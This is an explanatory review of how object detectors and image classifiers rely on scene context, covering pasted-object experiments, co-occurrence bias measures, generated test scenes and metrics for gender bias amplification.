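Rosenfeld and colleagues examined a case in which the detector YOLOv3 had labelled a partly visible cat "zebra". The label stayed "zebra" when they blacked out everything outside the cat's box, but changed to "cat" when they also blacked out the pixels inside the box that didn't belong to the cat. Those pixels had therefore contributed to the error.

The researchers then filled the area outside the box with random noise, and the label changed to "dog". This shows that pixels outside the box can also affect the label, but the original pixels there weren't needed for the zebra error. The test covers only one cat, and blacking out its surroundings also leaves a sharp silhouette, which may have helped the detector.

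### Possible causes

The simplest explanation is that the elephant hides part of another object. Excluding placements that overlap an object lowers the figure to 4.5 per cent, which suggests that this occlusion causes most of the changes. Even in the remaining placements, the elephant may hide scenery that the detector was using.

Pasting also leaves abrupt edges that rarely occur in photographs. Researchers can test the effect of these edges by blending the same object into the scene to different degrees. Removing an object and inpainting the gap avoids the cut-out's edges, although inpainting can leave traces of its own. In *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025), replacing a seal with generated ice sometimes raised a detector's confidence in a neighbouring seal.

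A third possible cause is non-maximum suppression, a step many detectors use to remove duplicate boxes. A detector often produces several boxes for one object, so this step keeps the most confident box and deletes others that overlap it too much. If the elephant covers a chair and the chair's box disappears, a couch box that the chair's box had suppressed may remain. That box can then suppress another, and the changes may spread across the picture. Comparing the boxes before and after this step would show whether it is the cause.

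The remaining causes concern how features from different parts of the picture mix. Faster R-CNN pools features over a rectangle, which usually includes pixels outside the object. Blanking those pixels, as in the cat test, measures their effect. Large receptive fields also bring in information from outside the rectangle. Rosenfeld and colleagues call both problems feature interference and think it may be the root cause of most of the errors.

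Kayhan and van Gemert (2022), in *Evaluating Context for Deep Object Detectors*, tested the effect of receptive fields with small artificial images. Each had a pullover or a shirt in the top left quarter, and the network had to tell which. The other quarters were black or held other clothes. One design cropped the garment from the image before processing it, another cropped it from the network's feature grid, as Faster R-CNN does, and a third used the whole grid:

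| Neighbouring clothes | Crop the image | Crop the features | No crop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.9% | 88.1% | 86.9% |
| Random | 87.9% | 86.7% | 83.7% |
| Always the same for each class | 87.9% | 99.7% | 100% |
| Swapped between classes after training | 87.9% | 1.8% | 0.0% |

Only cropping the image made the neighbours irrelevant. The networks could learn nothing about the garment from random neighbours, so the losses of 1.4 and 3.2 percentage points compared with black quarters are probably due to interference. The collapse after the swap instead occurred because those networks had learned to predict the garment from its neighbours.

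A detector might miss the elephant because its training pictures of living rooms contain no elephants. This learned expectation is the last candidate cause, and the only one that is context reliance in the sense used here. Interference, occlusion and rough edges could cause errors even if the training pictures often showed elephants in living rooms. To test for learned expectations, a researcher could paste an elephant and an armchair of similar size at the same position, with the same blending, and compare the results across many pairs.

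### Copying an object within its own picture

Rosenfeld and colleagues partly separated these causes by copying an object to another place in the same photograph. The copy was captured with the same camera and lighting as the rest of the scene, and it adds no new category. If unfamiliar combinations of objects caused all the errors, the errors should disappear in these images.

Rosenfeld and colleagues tested the detector on pictures made from four randomly chosen photographs, and it reported new, wrong objects. Such errors therefore don't require unfamiliar combinations of objects. Occlusion, pasted edges and interference all remain possible causes. The researchers give no error rate for this test.

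The test also does not rule out learned expectations. The detector labelled a cow's foot near a television as a "remote", and the bottom of a plant near a person's hand as a handbag or a cup. These labels suit the nearby objects, so the detector may have been using context to interpret an ambiguous fragment.

In their main experiment, a similar test, Wang and Su inserted objects from categories already in the photograph, resized them to match and never let them overlap existing objects. They reported changed detections in 13.1 per cent of 292,206 images. That total includes 9,386 images made by moving an object that had already caused an error, which were counted only if the error persisted. Without them, the rate is 10.2 per cent (28,959 of 282,820). Pasted edges and interference could explain these errors, but occlusion and unfamiliar combinations of categories could not easily do so.

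### Transformer and open-vocabulary detectors

Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar (2026), in *ContextShift*, tested five detectors, four of which work without non-maximum suppression. Three of the four are transformers descended from DETR, a design trained to return one box per object. The fourth is YOLO26, which predicts all its boxes in a single pass. Unlike Faster R-CNN, none of the four pools features over proposed rectangles.

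In one experiment, the researchers moved an object within its own photograph, without letting it overlap other labelled objects, and filled the hole by inpainting. In another, they put the only labelled object in a photograph onto a new scene. The table shows how much the number of missed objects rose compared with the original photographs:

| Detector | Suppresses overlapping boxes | Object moved | New scene |
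|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | Yes | +40.7% | +227.1% |
| Deformable DETR | No | +8.9% | +90.2% |
| D-FINE | No | +20.7% | +151.5% |
| RF-DETR | No | +12.0% | +183.9% |
| YOLO26 | No | −0.2% | +158.6% |

These are relative increases, so a rise of 100 per cent means twice as many misses. Faster R-CNN has the largest increase in both tests, as one would expect if suppression and rectangular pooling contributed. But the detectors also differ in training and in how many objects they missed to begin with, so the comparison can't isolate either cause.

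Moving an object hardly affected how often YOLO26 missed that object, but the model's misses across all labelled objects rose by 2.5 per cent. The additional misses must therefore have been among objects that hadn't moved. The effect is small, and the inpainted hole may have contributed to it, but suppression can't be the cause.

Newer detectors can work without non-maximum suppression and rectangular pooling, but they still mix features through convolution or attention, so interference and learned expectations could both still affect their detections. Changing the detector also can't remove occlusion or pasted edges, because these are in the image itself.

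Zlotnikov and colleagues repeated the new-scene test with five degrees of blending, from raw pasting to heavy smoothing, to check the effect of the pasted objects' edges. The size of the loss varied with the blending, but its pattern across scenes stayed much the same. They had ordered the scenes by normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI), a score from −1 to 1 for how much more or less often an object and a scene occur together than chance predicts.

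Detection fell more in the most suitable scenes than in moderately suitable ones, although it should improve steadily with suitability if learned expectations explained everything. The share of objects for which the detectors produced any adequately placed box, however low its confidence, fell by 22.5 per cent in the least suitable fifth of scenes, 3.6 per cent in the middle fifth and 9.9 per cent in the most suitable fifth. The large loss in unsuitable scenes fits context reliance. Zlotnikov and colleagues suggest that in very suitable scenes, the pasted object violates more specific expectations about lighting, size or position.

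A simpler explanation may be that the extreme groups contain more objects that are hard to detect. Unedited COCO photographs showed a similar pattern, which suggests that pasting isn't the whole explanation. But in those photographs each group contains different objects, so this check doesn't rule out differences in difficulty.

Open-vocabulary detectors, which look for whatever a text prompt describes, also miss objects added to scenes. Mütze, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?*, used inpainting, which avoids hard cut-out edges, to generate unusual objects on roads. On the same pictures, changing only the prompt from "object" to "something on the street" raised the share of objects missed by Grounding DINO, a transformer detector, from 16.4 to 54.3 per cent.

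Mütze and colleagues then generated objects at 2,000 random positions in each of several street scenes. Grounding DINO repeatedly missed objects in some areas and found them in others. These blind spots persisted when every object came from the prompt "robot", and their locations varied between scenes. A robot is about as unexpected on one part of a road as on another, so a mismatch between object and scene doesn't explain the pattern well. Local contrast or uneven inpainting might explain it. The researchers applied non-maximum suppression before counting detections, so the experiment doesn't rule out suppression as a cause.

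Unedited photographs avoid these problems. Li, Ling and colleagues (2025), in *ORIC*, tested detectors on objects that were present but unexpected in COCO scenes, or expected but absent. Grounding DINO 1.5 Pro and OWLv2 scored 72.5 and 72.0 out of 100 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. However, the researchers chose the unexpected objects from those that took up less of the picture, so some of the misses may be due to size.

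## Objects that usually appear together

The detector that labelled a cow's foot as a remote may have done so because a television was nearby. A model has a co-occurrence bias if its prediction about one object depends on whether another is present. Such a model may miss an object when its usual companion is absent, or report a missing object because its companion is present. *Don't Judge an Object by Its Context* (Singh, Mahajan and colleagues, 2020) illustrates both errors with kitchens. A classifier may fail to recognise a microwave without a refrigerator nearby, and it may report a refrigerator in a kitchen that has a microwave but no refrigerator.

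### Skis without skiers

Co-occurrence bias starts with an imbalance in the training data. COCO-Stuff adds labels for "stuff", such as road and ceiling, to COCO's object labels. Of the 2,209 images with skis in its training set, 2,180 also show a person and only 29 don't. Singh and colleagues reported 2,209 images with both, but Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *[Re] Don't Judge an Object by Its Context*, recounted them and confirmed with the original researchers that the correct number is 2,180.

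Given these numbers, the absence of a person is strong evidence against skis, but the presence of a person is much weaker evidence for them, because most people in COCO aren't skiing. Shetty and colleagues found the same one-sided pattern for skateboards, surfboards, tennis rackets and handbags, at least 90 per cent of which appear with a person. Computer mice, keyboards and monitors often appear together, so each is useful evidence for the others. Shetty and colleagues suggest that classifiers rely too much on a co-occurring object when it is easy to detect and the target object is small or hard to detect, like a mouse beside a monitor.

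Singh and colleagues tested the effect of the imbalance by fixing the number of training images for each of 20 categories and varying the share in which the object appeared without its companion. A higher share made the classifier better at recognising the object alone, which is good evidence that the imbalance is a cause. However, the training images then also included more examples of how unaccompanied objects look, so the experiment doesn't isolate what the classifier learned about the companion.

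### Comparing confidence with and without the companion

To find the most biased pairs, Singh and colleagues compared a classifier's average confidence in two groups of images. For an object b and a companion c, they calculated

bias(b, c) = (mean p(b) on images with b and c) / (mean p(b) on images with b but without c)

where p(b) is the probability the classifier gives to b. A ratio of 1 means that confidence is the same in both groups. The ratio for skis and people was 2.28, which would result from an average probability of 0.80 with a person and 0.35 without.

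The ratio for a pair of objects depends on which one the classifier is recognising. The figure for skis and people compares how well it recognises skis with and without people, and the ratio for recognising people with and without skis could be quite different.

Singh and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on 80 per cent of the COCO-Stuff training images and calculated the ratios on the rest. They considered only companions present in at least 20 per cent of an object's images, and kept the companion with the highest ratio for each object. They then selected the 20 objects with the highest ratios and measured average precision (AP) on the test images. These are some of the results:

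| Object | Companion | Ratio | AP with companion | AP without companion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | Dining table | 1.76 | 68.1% | 33.0% |
| Microwave | Oven | 2.08 | 60.9% | 35.3% |
| Skis | Person | 2.28 | 91.5% | 2.8% |
| Toaster | Ceiling | 3.70 | 5.0% | 7.6% |
| Tennis racket | Person | 4.15 | 97.6% | 53.5% |
| Skateboard | Person | 7.36 | 91.3% | 14.8% |
| Baseball glove | Person | 339.15 | 91.0% | 12.3% |
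| Mean of all 20 | | | 66.2% | 24.5% |

The ratio and the loss in AP often give different rankings of which objects are most affected. Skis have a much lower ratio than tennis rackets but lose twice as many points. Toasters have a fairly high ratio, although their AP is slightly better without the companion.

The ratio for baseball gloves is so high because its denominator, the average probability without a person, is tiny. An average probability can't exceed 1, so a ratio of 339 means that this average was below 0.003. Such averages can also come from very few images. The whole training set has only 29 pictures of skis without a person, so the fifth of it used for the ratios would contain about six.

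The AP figures exaggerate the effect of the companion for a different reason. Kim and colleagues explain that the test set has 984 images of skis with a person, 9 of skis without a person and 39,511 without skis. Both AP figures for skis use the same 39,511 images as negatives. Suppose a classifier finds 80 per cent of the skis in either group and wrongly reports skis in 40 of the other images. Its precision is then

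787 / (787 + 40) ≈ 95 per cent

for skis with a person, but only

7 / (7 + 40) ≈ 15 per cent

for skis without one. AP would therefore be much lower for unaccompanied skis even if the classifier found them just as often. The ratio avoids this problem, because it uses only images that contain the object.

Neither measure controls for other differences between the two groups of images. Singh and colleagues note that skateboards without a rider appear from more varied angles. When their classifiers still failed on unaccompanied objects, the image was often poorly lit or the object was distant and very small. These conditions would lower a classifier's confidence even if it ignored the companion.

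Images of a single object can also be easier to classify. Shetty and colleagues trained a classifier on COCO that scored 62 mAP on images with one labelled object and 57 on images with several. When they trained it only on images with several objects, the scores fell to 58 and 55. The score for single-object images fell more, as one would expect if the classifier had come to depend on other objects in the image, but only by about two points. The second training set was also smaller, which may explain some of the loss in both groups.

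The ratio also doesn't count false reports of an absent object, because it is calculated only from images that contain the object. A classifier could report skis in every image of a pedestrian without skis, and its ratio would not change.

### The 2021 replication

Kim and colleagues had no access to the original code, so they rebuilt the experiment from the paper and emails with Singh and colleagues. On the original 20 pairs, their classifier scored 65.0 mAP with the companion and 23.9 without it, close to the 66.2 and 24.5 that Singh and colleagues reported.

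The list of the most biased categories was less stable. On COCO-Stuff, 18 of Kim and colleagues' 20 categories were also on the original list. On DeepFashion, which contains clothing photographs labelled with attributes such as "striped", only 10 were, though Singh and colleagues had cleaned the original list by hand. Kim and colleagues expected some variation because the ratio depends on the trained classifier as well as the data. Even the small change in the COCO-Stuff list lowered the same classifier's score on images without the companion by 3.3 points, to 20.6 mAP.

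The replication confirms the large difference in AP, but it used the same test sets, so it has the same imbalance between the groups. It gives less reason to trust a ranking of individual pairs.

### Erasing one object at a time

Shetty and colleagues erased objects from photographs and filled the gaps by inpainting. This kept the camera angle, lighting and remaining objects the same, so they could compare versions of the same photograph instead of different photographs.

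Take a photograph with a keyboard, a monitor and a mouse. One edited copy lacks the keyboard, another lacks the monitor and a third lacks the mouse. A classifier that recognises keyboards should give "keyboard" a higher score on either copy that still contains the keyboard than on the copy without it. On the strict count, a photograph is a violation if

S(keyboard erased) > lowest S(one companion erased)

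where S is the classifier's score for "keyboard". The milder count uses the average score over the copies with a companion erased instead of the lowest.

Averaged over the COCO categories, the violation rate was 34 per cent on the strict count and 24 per cent on the milder one. The strict rate was 58 per cent for keyboards and over 90 per cent for computer mice, although the AP for mice on ordinary photographs was 88 per cent. Zebras, elephants and giraffes had high AP and few violations, probably because they look distinctive.

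The strict count tends to be higher in crowded pictures. Suppose that erasing any one companion has a 10 per cent chance of producing a violation, independently of the others. A picture with one companion then has a 10 per cent chance of counting as a violation, while a picture with five has a chance of

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41 per cent

Objects that usually appear among many others, such as cutlery, may therefore look worse than objects that usually appear with only one other, even if no single co-occurring object matters more. The milder count is less sensitive to this.

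A violation also doesn't show which of the two errors the classifier made, or whether its final answer was wrong. In one of Shetty and colleagues' examples, the score for "keyboard" was 4.67 with the keyboard erased and the monitors kept, but 1.99 with the keyboard kept and the monitors erased. Since these scores are above 1, they must be from before the sigmoid function, and they correspond to probabilities of about 0.99 and 0.88. With a cut-off of 0.5, the classifier would correctly report the keyboard when the monitors are erased, but would also wrongly report it when the keyboard itself is erased.

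Inpainting can itself cause violations if it leaves traces of the erased keyboard. Erasing a person may also damage the edge of the skateboard under their feet, because Shetty and colleagues enlarged each mask slightly before filling it. They didn't erase objects that covered more than 30 per cent of the picture, because the program filled such large gaps poorly.

### The sidewalk that depends on cars

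Shetty and colleagues also tested a segmentation model, which assigns a category to every pixel. They scored each category with the same overlap measure used for detectors' boxes, but applied it to regions of pixels. When they erased the cars, the score for sidewalks changed by more than a set threshold in 22 per cent of images, and the score for roads did so in 21 per cent. The model often seemed to use cars to distinguish roads from sidewalks.

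Unedited photographs showed a similar pattern. The score for sidewalks was 0.67 in 258 images with cars and 0.40 in 149 images without them, and the score for roads was 0.86 with cars and 0.68 without. Streets without cars may look different in other ways, so this comparison alone would be weak evidence, but together with the edited pictures it makes it quite likely that the scores depend on cars being present.

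To check whether inpainting itself changed the predictions, Shetty and colleagues flipped the car's mask horizontally and inpainted that part of the picture instead, leaving the car in place. In the examples they show, the predictions hardly changed. For most pairs of categories, removing one also had little effect on predictions for the other, which would be surprising if inpainting disrupted the model.

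Some of these dependencies are reasonable. Erasing a plant affected the segmentation of its pot in 50 per cent of cases, often because the model relabelled the pot as a trash can, which an empty pot may well look like. In a few cases, erasing an object helped. For example, removing an armchair made it easier to separate chairs from sofas.

### Measuring how typical a pair is

Normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI), which Zlotnikov and colleagues used to match objects with scenes, also works for pairs of object categories in a collection of images. If p(a) and p(b) are the shares of images that contain each category, and p(a, b) is the share that contains both, then

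NPMI(a, b) = log[p(a, b) / (p(a) × p(b))] / −log p(a, b)

Suppose a collection has 10,000 images, with a toaster in 100, a microwave in 400 and both in 60. If the two were independent, they would share about 0.01 × 0.04 × 10,000 = 4 images. They actually share 15 times as many, so

NPMI = log 15 / −log 0.006 ≈ 2.71 / 5.12 ≈ 0.53

The score is 1 if two categories always appear together and 0 if they are independent, and it approaches −1 as images containing both become rarer than chance predicts.

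Normalized pointwise mutual information (NPMI) measures how often two objects appear together, adjusted for how common each one is. If half of all images contain a person, and so do half of the toaster images, the score for toasters and people is 0. A simple count of shared images would suggest that people typically appear with almost every object, because people are in so many images.

NPMI gives each pair of objects a single score. In the example, 60 per cent of toaster images contain a microwave, but only 15 per cent of microwave images contain a toaster, and the score of 0.53 doesn't show this difference. NPMI also ignores how objects are arranged, so a skateboard under someone's feet counts the same as one leaning against a wall behind them. Most importantly, NPMI describes the images rather than the model, so researchers have to compare a model's accuracy on typical and atypical combinations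 to measure its bias.

### Typical and atypical photographs in COCO

In *Stranger Things*, Gairola, Xie and colleagues (2026) made this comparison with recent models. They calculated NPMI for pairs of the 80 COCO categories from 117,266 training images. In a separate check, five people rated how often 200 pairs occur together in real scenes, and their ratings largely agreed with NPMI (rank correlation 0.81).

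For each category, the researchers treated roughly the top fifth of its possible companions by NPMI as typical and the bottom fifth as atypical. They excluded companions with too few shared images. A test photograph of a dog counts as typical if it contains at least one of the dog's typical companions and none of its atypical ones, and as atypical if the reverse is true. Typical photographs were far more common, so the researchers used only some of them, leaving 465 typical and 389 atypical photographs across 64 categories.

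All five families of models did worse on the atypical photographs, by 5.4 to 11.0 percentage points. These are some of the gaps:

| Model | Type | Measure | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-DINO, ResNet-50 version | Detector with a fixed list of categories | mAP | 9.5 points |
| Co-DINO, Swin-L version | Detector with a fixed list of categories | mAP | 5.4 points |
| Grounding DINO | Open-vocabulary detector | mAP | 6.3 points |
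| DINOv3 | Network trained without labels, plus a trained last layer | F1 | 8.6 points |
| CLIP | Vision-language model | mAP | 9.5 points |
| OpenCLIP | Vision-language model | mAP | 11.0 points |

The fifth family, represented by LLaVA-OneVision, consists of models that answer questions about images. The measures differ between families, so gaps are comparable only within a family. The table can't show, for example, whether DINOv3 is more biased than Grounding DINO.

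The exact sizes of the gaps are also uncertain. Of the 64 categories, 28 have fewer than three atypical photographs. Comparing the top and bottom 20 per cent of companions may have made the gaps look larger than other cuts would. When Gairola and colleagues defined typical and atypical companions as the top and bottom 50, 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent, the gaps for a Co-DINO detector with standard training were 9.2, 5.1, 3.9, 9.2 and 4.9 points. If NPMI alone determined the gap, the gap should grow as the groups become more extreme. In all eight versions of the detector that they tested this way, the 20 per cent cut gave the largest gap or came within 0.1 points of it.

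Still, every version had a gap at every cut. A gap also remained when the researchers sorted the COCO photographs using NPMI from Objects365, a separate image collection, although it shrank from 9.2 to 8.1 points for the standard detector. The direction of the effect is therefore more certain than its size. But the comparison has the same weakness as the ratio, because typical and atypical photographs contain different objects, which may not be equally hard to recognise.

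### Generated scenes with unlikely companions

Nearly half of all category pairs never appear together in the photographs of COCO's validation set, so Gairola and colleagues built STRANGE-Bench, a collection of 5,523 generated scenes. Each scene has a main object and up to five other objects, which are all meant to be either typical or atypical of it and of one another. Some scenes combine objects that never appear together in COCO's training images, such as a zebra and a toaster.

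A language model writes a caption for each set of objects, and the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large turns the caption into a picture. Other programs reject pictures that lack a requested object or contain an unrequested one. Only 44.6 per cent of the scenes remained after these checks and the final balancing of the groups.

The number of companions affected models differently. The table shows results for DINOv3 with all its weights trained further on COCO, and for Co-DINO with standard training. In the scenes without companions, "atypical" refers to an unusual background:

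| Companions | DINOv3, typical (F1) | DINOv3, atypical (F1) | Co-DINO, typical (mAP) | Co-DINO, atypical (mAP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91.3% | 92.0% | 90.8% | 87.9% |
| 1 | 91.0% | 79.2% | 90.5% | 87.0% |
| 2 | 89.2% | 64.2% | 87.3% | 79.0% |
| 3 | 88.3% | 54.0% | 86.9% | 78.4% |
| 4 | 88.6% | 48.0% | 85.5% | 77.3% |

DINOv3's score halved as more atypical companion objects were added but hardly changed with typical ones, so crowding alone doesn't explain the drop. The generated look of the images doesn't explain it either, because the model did well on objects without companions, even against unusual backgrounds. Co-DINO's gap rose to about 8 points with two companions and then levelled off.

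The gap also grew steadily for CLIP, OpenCLIP and the version of DINOv3 with only its last layer trained, where it rose from 10.8 to 37.2 points. LLaVA-OneVision's gaps were smaller and didn't grow with the number of companions.

Part of DINOv3's drop may reflect lower confidence rather than an inability to tell objects apart. Its F1 score counts an object as reported only if its probability is at least 0.5. If unusual neighboring objects lower the probability of a toaster in the scene from 0.7 to 0.4, the network misses it, even if it still gives "toaster" a higher probability than any object absent from the scene. CLIP's and OpenCLIP's gaps don't depend on such a threshold, because mAP uses only the ranking of images.

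### What people saw in the scenes

Gairola and colleagues checked whether the unusual scenes were badly drawn. They asked people to list every category they could identify in 100 scenes with a single object and 100 scenes from the group where the main object appears with objects that never share an image with it in COCO. They didn't tell people what the main object was.

| | Single object | Companions never seen together in COCO | Change |
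|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98.3% | 97.3% | −1.0 points |
| DINOv3 trained further on COCO | 98.0% | 67.0% | −31.0 points |

The percentages are the share of scenes in which people or the network named the main object. Since people could recognise almost all the objects, missing or badly deformed objects can't explain a loss of 31 points. The figures for people are averages over three raters. The researchers excluded a fourth, who had passed every scene on three of four criteria in a separate quality check, but including that rater would hardly change the result.

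The check used an earlier, less strictly filtered version of the collection. This probably makes little difference to the conclusion, since people could recognise the objects even before the researchers removed more of the flawed scenes.

The image generator learned from pictures in which some objects usually appear together, so it might draw a zebra's texture less accurately beside a toaster than beside a giraffe. In the quality check, raters identified the main object about equally often in typical and atypical scenes, with differences of at most 1.1 points. That rules out obvious flaws, but a network may still react to subtle ones that people overlook. A DINOv3 network trained on pictures with pasted-in objects provides better evidence against flaws as the explanation. It lost only 4.0 points on the same scenes, so the pictures contained enough information for a network to recognise most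 of the objects.

The size of the gap also depends on the image generator. Gairola and colleagues made new versions of some scenes with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a smaller model from the same family. With three companions, Co-DINO's gap rose from 7.6 to 10.6 points, while Grounding DINO's fell from 3.6 to 1.8. Only 67 scenes of each kind passed the checks, so some of the change may be due to chance. Both generators come from the same developer and may share flaws.

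Grounding DINO's results need particular caution because the researchers also used it to filter the scenes. They discarded any picture in which it reported an unrequested object, whether or not the object was really there. This probably removed scenes in which Grounding DINO would have reported an absent companion, which is one of the two errors that co-occurrence bias can cause. Its average gap of 2.4 points across scenes with up to four companions may therefore be too small.

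The scenes also don't measure how often such combinations appear in the images models are used on. COCO's training images are a poor basis for estimating this, because a pair missing from them may occur elsewhere. Of the pairs of main object and companion in the never-seen group, 36.4 per cent were also missing from the 1.7 million training images of Objects365, but the rest appeared together in at least one.

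## Scene context and the amplification of gender bias

A classifier that relies on the presence of people to recognise skis may also rely on their apparent gender. Men outnumber women by about 2.5 to 1 in the COCO pictures that researchers use to study this, and the ratio varies depending on which object is in the picture. A model can therefore use a person's apparent gender as evidence about which objects are present, or use the objects and the scene as evidence about the person's gender. Nearly all the research uses two labels, "man" and "woman", which record how a person looked to an annotator.

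If two thirds of the people cooking in the training photographs are women, a model reproduces this correlation when women make up two thirds of the people it labels as cooking in similar photographs. It amplifies the bias only if the share is higher. *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* (2024) explains that a model that predicts a label at different rates for women and men doesn't amplify bias if the training data contain the same difference. Such a model may still be unfair, because it repeats whatever stereotypes the data contain.

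### The cooking example

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, measured bias amplification on two datasets, imSitu and COCO. The imSitu labels give the activity in each photograph and who or what plays each role in it, such as the person cooking. For COCO, they inferred gender from the captions and studied 66 kinds of object that often appear with people. Their models scored gender together with the activity or objects and returned the highest-scoring combination.

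The bias score of an activity or object o towards a gender g is

b(o, g) = c(o, g) / Σ c(o, g′)

where c(o, g) is the number of pictures with both, and the sum runs over the two genders. Suppose the training set has 60 pictures of women cooking and 40 of men cooking, so the score towards women is 0.60. On new pictures from the same source, the model reports 45 women cooking and 15 men. The score is now 45/60 = 0.75, and the amplification is 0.15. With 36 women and 24 men, the score would have stayed at 0.60, even if many of the individual answers were wrong.

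In imSitu, women made up 67 per cent of the people cooking in the training pictures and 84 per cent in the model's predictions. The abstract's figures of 33 and 68 per cent are roughly the gaps between women's share and men's, though other writers may quote them as women's shares. The average amplification was 0.042 across all activities in the test set and 0.040 across the objects in COCO.

A model can amplify a correlation simply by choosing the likeliest answer every time. If the cook's gender is clear in half the pictures, and the model answers "woman" in the rest because most cooks in its training data were women, it will report women in

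0.5 × 67 + 0.5 × 100 = 83.5 per cent

of the pictures. That is close to the 84 per cent that Zhao and colleagues observed, though they didn't test whether it happened this way. *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification* (2018) proves a related result for a family of simple classifiers. Even the most accurate classifier possible will over-predict the commoner class when the image features are less informative than the class frequencies.

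Zhao and colleagues' correction leaves the trained model unchanged and adjusts its answers to the whole test set. If men's share of an activity in those answers differs from their share in the training data by more than 5 percentage points, a program lowers the scores of the over-represented combination of gender and activity and recomputes the answers, for up to 100 rounds. This removed 40.5 per cent of the average amplification for activities and 47.5 per cent for objects, and accuracy fell by at most 0.13 points. Men's share of the cooks rose only from 16 to 20 per cent. The method needs all the test pictures at once and assumes they have the same gender ratios as the training data.

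### Why balanced labels are not enough

The 2017 score applies only to models that predict gender, which most object classifiers don't. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, replaced it with a measure called leakage. They trained a second network, the attacker, to predict a person's gender from only the list of objects or the activity in the picture. If the attacker does better with the model's outputs than with the true labels, the outputs reveal more about gender than the task requires.

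Models also make mistakes, which would hide some of this information if they were random. The researchers therefore flipped true labels at random until they were only as accurate as the model, and used the attacker's score on these labels as the baseline. They did this for all the training data and for a smaller set in which each label occurred about equally often with men and women:

| Training pictures | True labels | True labels with random errors | Model's outputs | Amplification |
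|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, all | 67.7% | 60.5% | 70.5% | 9.9 points |
| COCO, balanced | 53.2% | 52.9% | 63.2% | 10.4 points |
| imSitu, all | 68.3% | 56.5% | 76.9% | 20.5 points |
| imSitu, balanced | 54.0% | 53.2% | 74.8% | 21.6 points |

Random guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. Balancing removed most of the information about gender from the labels but left the amplification about the same. Wang and colleagues think that unlabelled features cause the amplification. For example, a set with equal numbers of men and women cooking may still show children in many of the cooking pictures. If the model learns to associate children with cooking, and children appear more often with women across all the pictures, it will predict "cooking" more often for women.

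The size of the amplification is less certain than the failure of balancing. The attacker received raw scores from the model but only yes-or-no values for the true labels, and raw scores carry more information. For example, a slightly raised score for "handbag" can indicate that the person is a woman even when the model correctly reports no handbag. This could inflate the results in every row of the table, so it doesn't explain why balancing made so little difference.

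To reduce leakage, the researchers trained the classifier against a critic, a network that predicts gender from the classifier's internal features. Training rewarded the classifier both for recognising objects and for making the critic fail. On COCO, this cut amplification from 9.9 to 4.6 points and lowered F1 from 53.8 to 52.5. Blacking out the box around each person gave a similar amplification of 5.3 points, but F1 fell to 41.8 because the boxes also hid objects. The 2017 correction didn't reduce leakage. With it, a model that predicts gender went from 12.9 to 13.2 points.

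### From gender to object, or from object to gender

Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, found further problems with the 2017 score. The score treats an object as associated with men if men appear in more than half of its pictures, even though men appear in 71 per cent of all pictures. Men are in 56 per cent of the pictures with ovens, so the score counts ovens as male, although ovens appear with women more often than chance predicts. When the model's predictions lowered men's share further, they strengthened the association between women and ovens, but the score gave an amplification of −0.10. The same problem affects Zhao and colleagues' statement that 86.6 per cent of COCO's objects are biased towards men, because the average score of those objects was 0.65, which is below men's share of all pictures.

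The 2017 score also can't show whether gender influenced the prediction of the object or the object influenced the prediction of gender. Wang and Russakovsky measure the two directions separately. For a gender a and an object t, they calculate

gender to object: Δ = P(model reports t | a) − P(t | a)

object to gender: Δ = P(model reports a | t) − P(a | t)

The metric keeps the sign of Δ if a and t occur together more often than they would by chance, reverses it otherwise, and averages over all pairs. A positive result means the model strengthens the correlations in the data.

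Men's share of pictures with keyboards was 70 per cent in the data and 83 per cent in the model's predictions. Among pictures that really contained a keyboard, the model reported a man in 78 per cent, compared with the true 70 per cent. But it reported keyboards in only 0.20 per cent of pictures of men, below the true rate of 0.32 per cent. The amplification therefore seems to come from the prediction of gender, not from adding keyboards to pictures of men, so a correction should start with the gender prediction.

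In another experiment, the researchers hid the people in COCO pictures and trained a network to predict both the objects and the gender:

| People in the pictures | 2017 score | Gender to object | Object to gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible | 0.010 | 0.001 | 0.027 |
| Roughly masked | 0.014 | −0.004 | 0.043 |
| Fully masked | 0.019 | −0.005 | 0.049 |

Masking the people left the network with little information except the surroundings, so its gender predictions followed the objects more closely. This increase is fairly clear when fully masked people are compared with visible ones, but the difference between the two kinds of mask is within the variation between training runs.

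Much of the amplification in COCO arose simply because the original model over-predicted men in general. It predicted "man" for 75.6 per cent of pictures, although only 71.2 per cent showed men. When Wang and Russakovsky changed the cut-off so that the two rates matched, the 2017 score fell from 0.040 to 0.001, compared with 0.021 after Zhao and colleagues' correction. Some associations may still be harmful when the average is close to zero, because errors like the one for ovens can cancel amplification elsewhere.

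According to *DPA* (2024), the directional score is always zero when the dataset is balanced, whatever the model predicts, so it would miss the amplification that Wang and colleagues found after balancing. *DPA* proposes a score that is based on predictability, like leakage, and keeps the two directions separate. It also criticises the score that *Men Also Do Laundry* (2022) uses for combinations of attributes, because that score is positive even when a model weakens a bias.

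### When amplification grows

In *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022) used artificial groups instead of gender to find out what makes amplification stronger. They sorted small images into two classes and inverted the colours of some, so that inverted and ordinary images formed the two groups. They could set the correlation between class and group exactly by inverting more images in one class than in the other. They measured amplification from group to class with Wang and Russakovsky's score.

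Amplification generally rose with the correlation, then disappeared as the correlation became nearly perfect, because a perfect correlation can't get stronger. It was also zero when the data had no correlation. Hall and colleagues say this is because there was no bias to amplify, but the blind spot that *DPA* describes would have made the score about zero anyway.

The most useful finding is that amplification depends on whether the group or the class is easier to recognise. Early in training, networks used the inverted colours as a shortcut to the class and strongly amplified the correlation. Amplification declined as they learned to recognise the objects. When the researchers swapped the roles, so that the inversion was the class and the object was the group, the networks weakened the correlation early in training. In a further test, the researchers blended one image that determined the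 class with another that determined the group. Amplification became positive only when the group's image was more visible.

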